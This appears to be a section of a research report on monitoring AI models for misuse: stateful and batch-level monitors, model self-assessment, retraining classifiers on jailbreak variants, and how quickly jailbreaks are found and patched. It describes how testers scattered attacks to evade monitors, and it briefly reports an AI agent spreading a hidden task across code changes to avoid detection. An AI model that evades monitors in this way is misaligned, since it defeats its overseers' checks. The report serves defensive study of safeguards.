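The stateful monitor did better, but it still made too many mistakes for any company to let it refuse users on its own. With a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 mistaken refusals daily. Attacks are presumably much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

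Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and groups then attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that new file names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems.

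The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too. The testers reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts, and the monitor flagged these more often as related activity built up across sessions, so opening new accounts didn't give the testers a fresh start. Within a single conversation, a longer history improved detection only up to a point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result from another experiment, where an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Showing monitors more history didn't help, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught the agent.

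A patient attacker can still get through. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that requests split into parts often evaded a stateful monitor, and Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard to disguise the attack can hide much of the evidence. Neither result is strong evidence about a search like AISI's, which sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a single classifier. A search that long probably leaves a clearer trail than a hacking task divided into a few dozen pieces.

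### Monitoring after the answer

Batch-level monitoring, which AISI recommended after its attack, looks for misuse across many queries or accounts. It can run later, whereas a monitor that refuses requests has to decide while the user waits. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company planned to use batch-level monitoring for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Classifiers too slow or expensive for live use check conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks in use and estimate how often new ones appear. Anthropic also vets customers who need unfiltered access and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

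This plan assumes that a weapons project takes dozens of queries over weeks or months, so catching someone after the first few answers still prevents most of the harm. Anthropic's public demonstration gives some support to the assumption that attackers keep leaving evidence after an early success. Participants who had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to get the last one. But the company acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help.

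*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to check every conversation at Anthropic that uses less computation. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the exchange. Because the model has already processed the conversation, this adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

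On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count misuse that both miss. Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, so it may miss the same cases that model does.

A 1% false-positive rate is also 20 times the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused live queries. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Self-assessment would correctly flag about 7,800 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 99,900 harmless ones, so 93% of its flags would be mistakes. Staff couldn't read every flagged conversation, and the system couldn't reasonably block them all.

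Grouping the flags makes them much more useful. According to 凤凰网, the system groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. If false flags were independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations a day would get one false flag a day on average, and ten or more only about once in 13 million days. An account with 20 harmful conversations among its 100 would get about 16 flags.

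If the attacker spread those 20 conversations over 20 accounts, each account would get fewer than two flags a day and look nearly normal. The company would then have to group conversations by content, as Brown and colleagues did. False flags aren't really independent. A virologist's work may trigger them every day, so a person has to look at the account before closing it.

Anthropic also tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. 凤凰网 reports that this cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording triggered a block and try another. They get no such feedback when the assessment runs in the background.

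Another possible explanation comes from an objection in O'Shei (2026), *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a jailbreak that gets the model to cooperate may also affect its judgment of the conversation. A separate classifier doesn't have this weakness, at least not in the same form. If O'Shei is right, hiding the assessment would help less, because some jailbreaks would fool it without any tuning. The fall from 79% to 54% is consistent with both explanations.

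Self-assessment has found serious misuse that other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out that outsiders don't have access to the companies' monitoring systems, so they can't easily measure that share.

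### Customers who want no records

Batch-level monitoring depends on stored conversations, but some businesses insist on zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of their prompts and answers. A bank or hospital may have good reasons for this, but if somebody steals its account key and uses it to search for a jailbreak, the provider has no history to examine. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials.

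Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, announced it in September 2026, and began public testing in November. It planned to introduce the product in phases and, in the meantime, offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so monitoring that needs stored conversations couldn't cover their use of those models.

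*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that customers also investigate the alerts themselves. This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to stop them too. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, or is a reseller that doesn't ask questions. A search spread over several customers would also be hard to detect unless Anthropic could compare their alerts.

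A provider could instead keep only a numerical summary of each query. Chen and colleagues stored pictures this way, partly because keeping the originals would have risked users' privacy. The provider could still notice long runs of similar queries, but nobody could read the originals to check whether an alert was justified. A summary may also reveal something about the text.

### Retraining on a few examples

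A company can retrain its classifier on a jailbreak it has found, but one example may teach the classifier to recognise only that exact wording. Peng and colleagues' *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed having a language model write many variations on each reported jailbreak and training the classifier on those as well.

Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues describe, split them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

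This is a better test than replaying the same jailbreaks, because the retrained classifier had not seen the later attacks. But the testers had written those attacks against the old classifier, and nobody searched for a way past the new one. The 20-fold improvement, like the results of Anthropic's replays of old attacks during its work with Anvil, probably overstates how well the classifier would do against an attacker who starts searching again.

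Retraining also raised the false positive rate on some sets of harmless questions, such as those on advanced biology, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably fix this. But collecting and checking that data takes time, and a company in a hurry may accept the false positives, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

Some jailbreaks exploit a weakness in the design that retraining cannot remove. Anthropic's plan allows weeks or months to fix these. One such repair replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

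### Finding, noticing and patching

How long a jailbreak stays useful depends on the time the company takes to notice it and the time it takes to patch the filter. How often attackers have a working jailbreak also depends on how long they take to find the next one. If finding takes F days on average, noticing takes N and patching takes P, and the attacker starts again after each patch, then a jailbreak is available for a share

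(N + P) / (F + N + P)

of the time. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If noticing and patching together took five days, that would allow for a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days.

The result is much worse against a fast private search. Anvil took up to 48 hours to find its biology jailbreaks. If an outsider could do the same, and the company still took five days to notice and patch each jailbreak, the outsider would have a working one 71% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the company would have to notice and patch each one within about five hours. Training and evaluating a new classifier would take roughly half of that time.

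Outsiders lack many of Anvil's advantages, so this is a pessimistic case. But Anthropic's estimate covered only public jailbreaks. The company wrote in May 2025 that an attacker was unlikely to find a good jailbreak privately well before bounty hunters or other researchers did. AISI's attack and Anvil later showed how well an automated search can work.

The table gives the main public figures for each stage.

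| Stage | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Finding | At least 33 hours, and 50 on average, for the four people who passed every level of Anthropic's public demonstration; 7 hours for an AISI expert; up to 48 hours for Anvil |
| Noticing | No typical time in Anthropic's safeguards report |
| Patching | Often 1 to 10 days in Anthropic's plan, or weeks to months for a new kind of defence; at most 18 days from the export order to the new classifier for Fable 5 |

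It is hard to measure how long a company takes to notice jailbreaks because it can time only the ones it eventually notices. The ones it never finds are left out of the average, which makes the company look faster than it is. Gaps in coverage can also last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The length of the gap doesn't show when anyone noticed it, but a fast retraining process can't help until someone notices the problem.

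Bug bounties make it easier to measure how well a company detects attackers, because the company can find out afterwards when each tester first got past the filter. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic to see how well they identified people bypassing its defences. It could use the same data to work out how many hours passed between a tester's first success and the first alert, and how many testers never triggered an alert.
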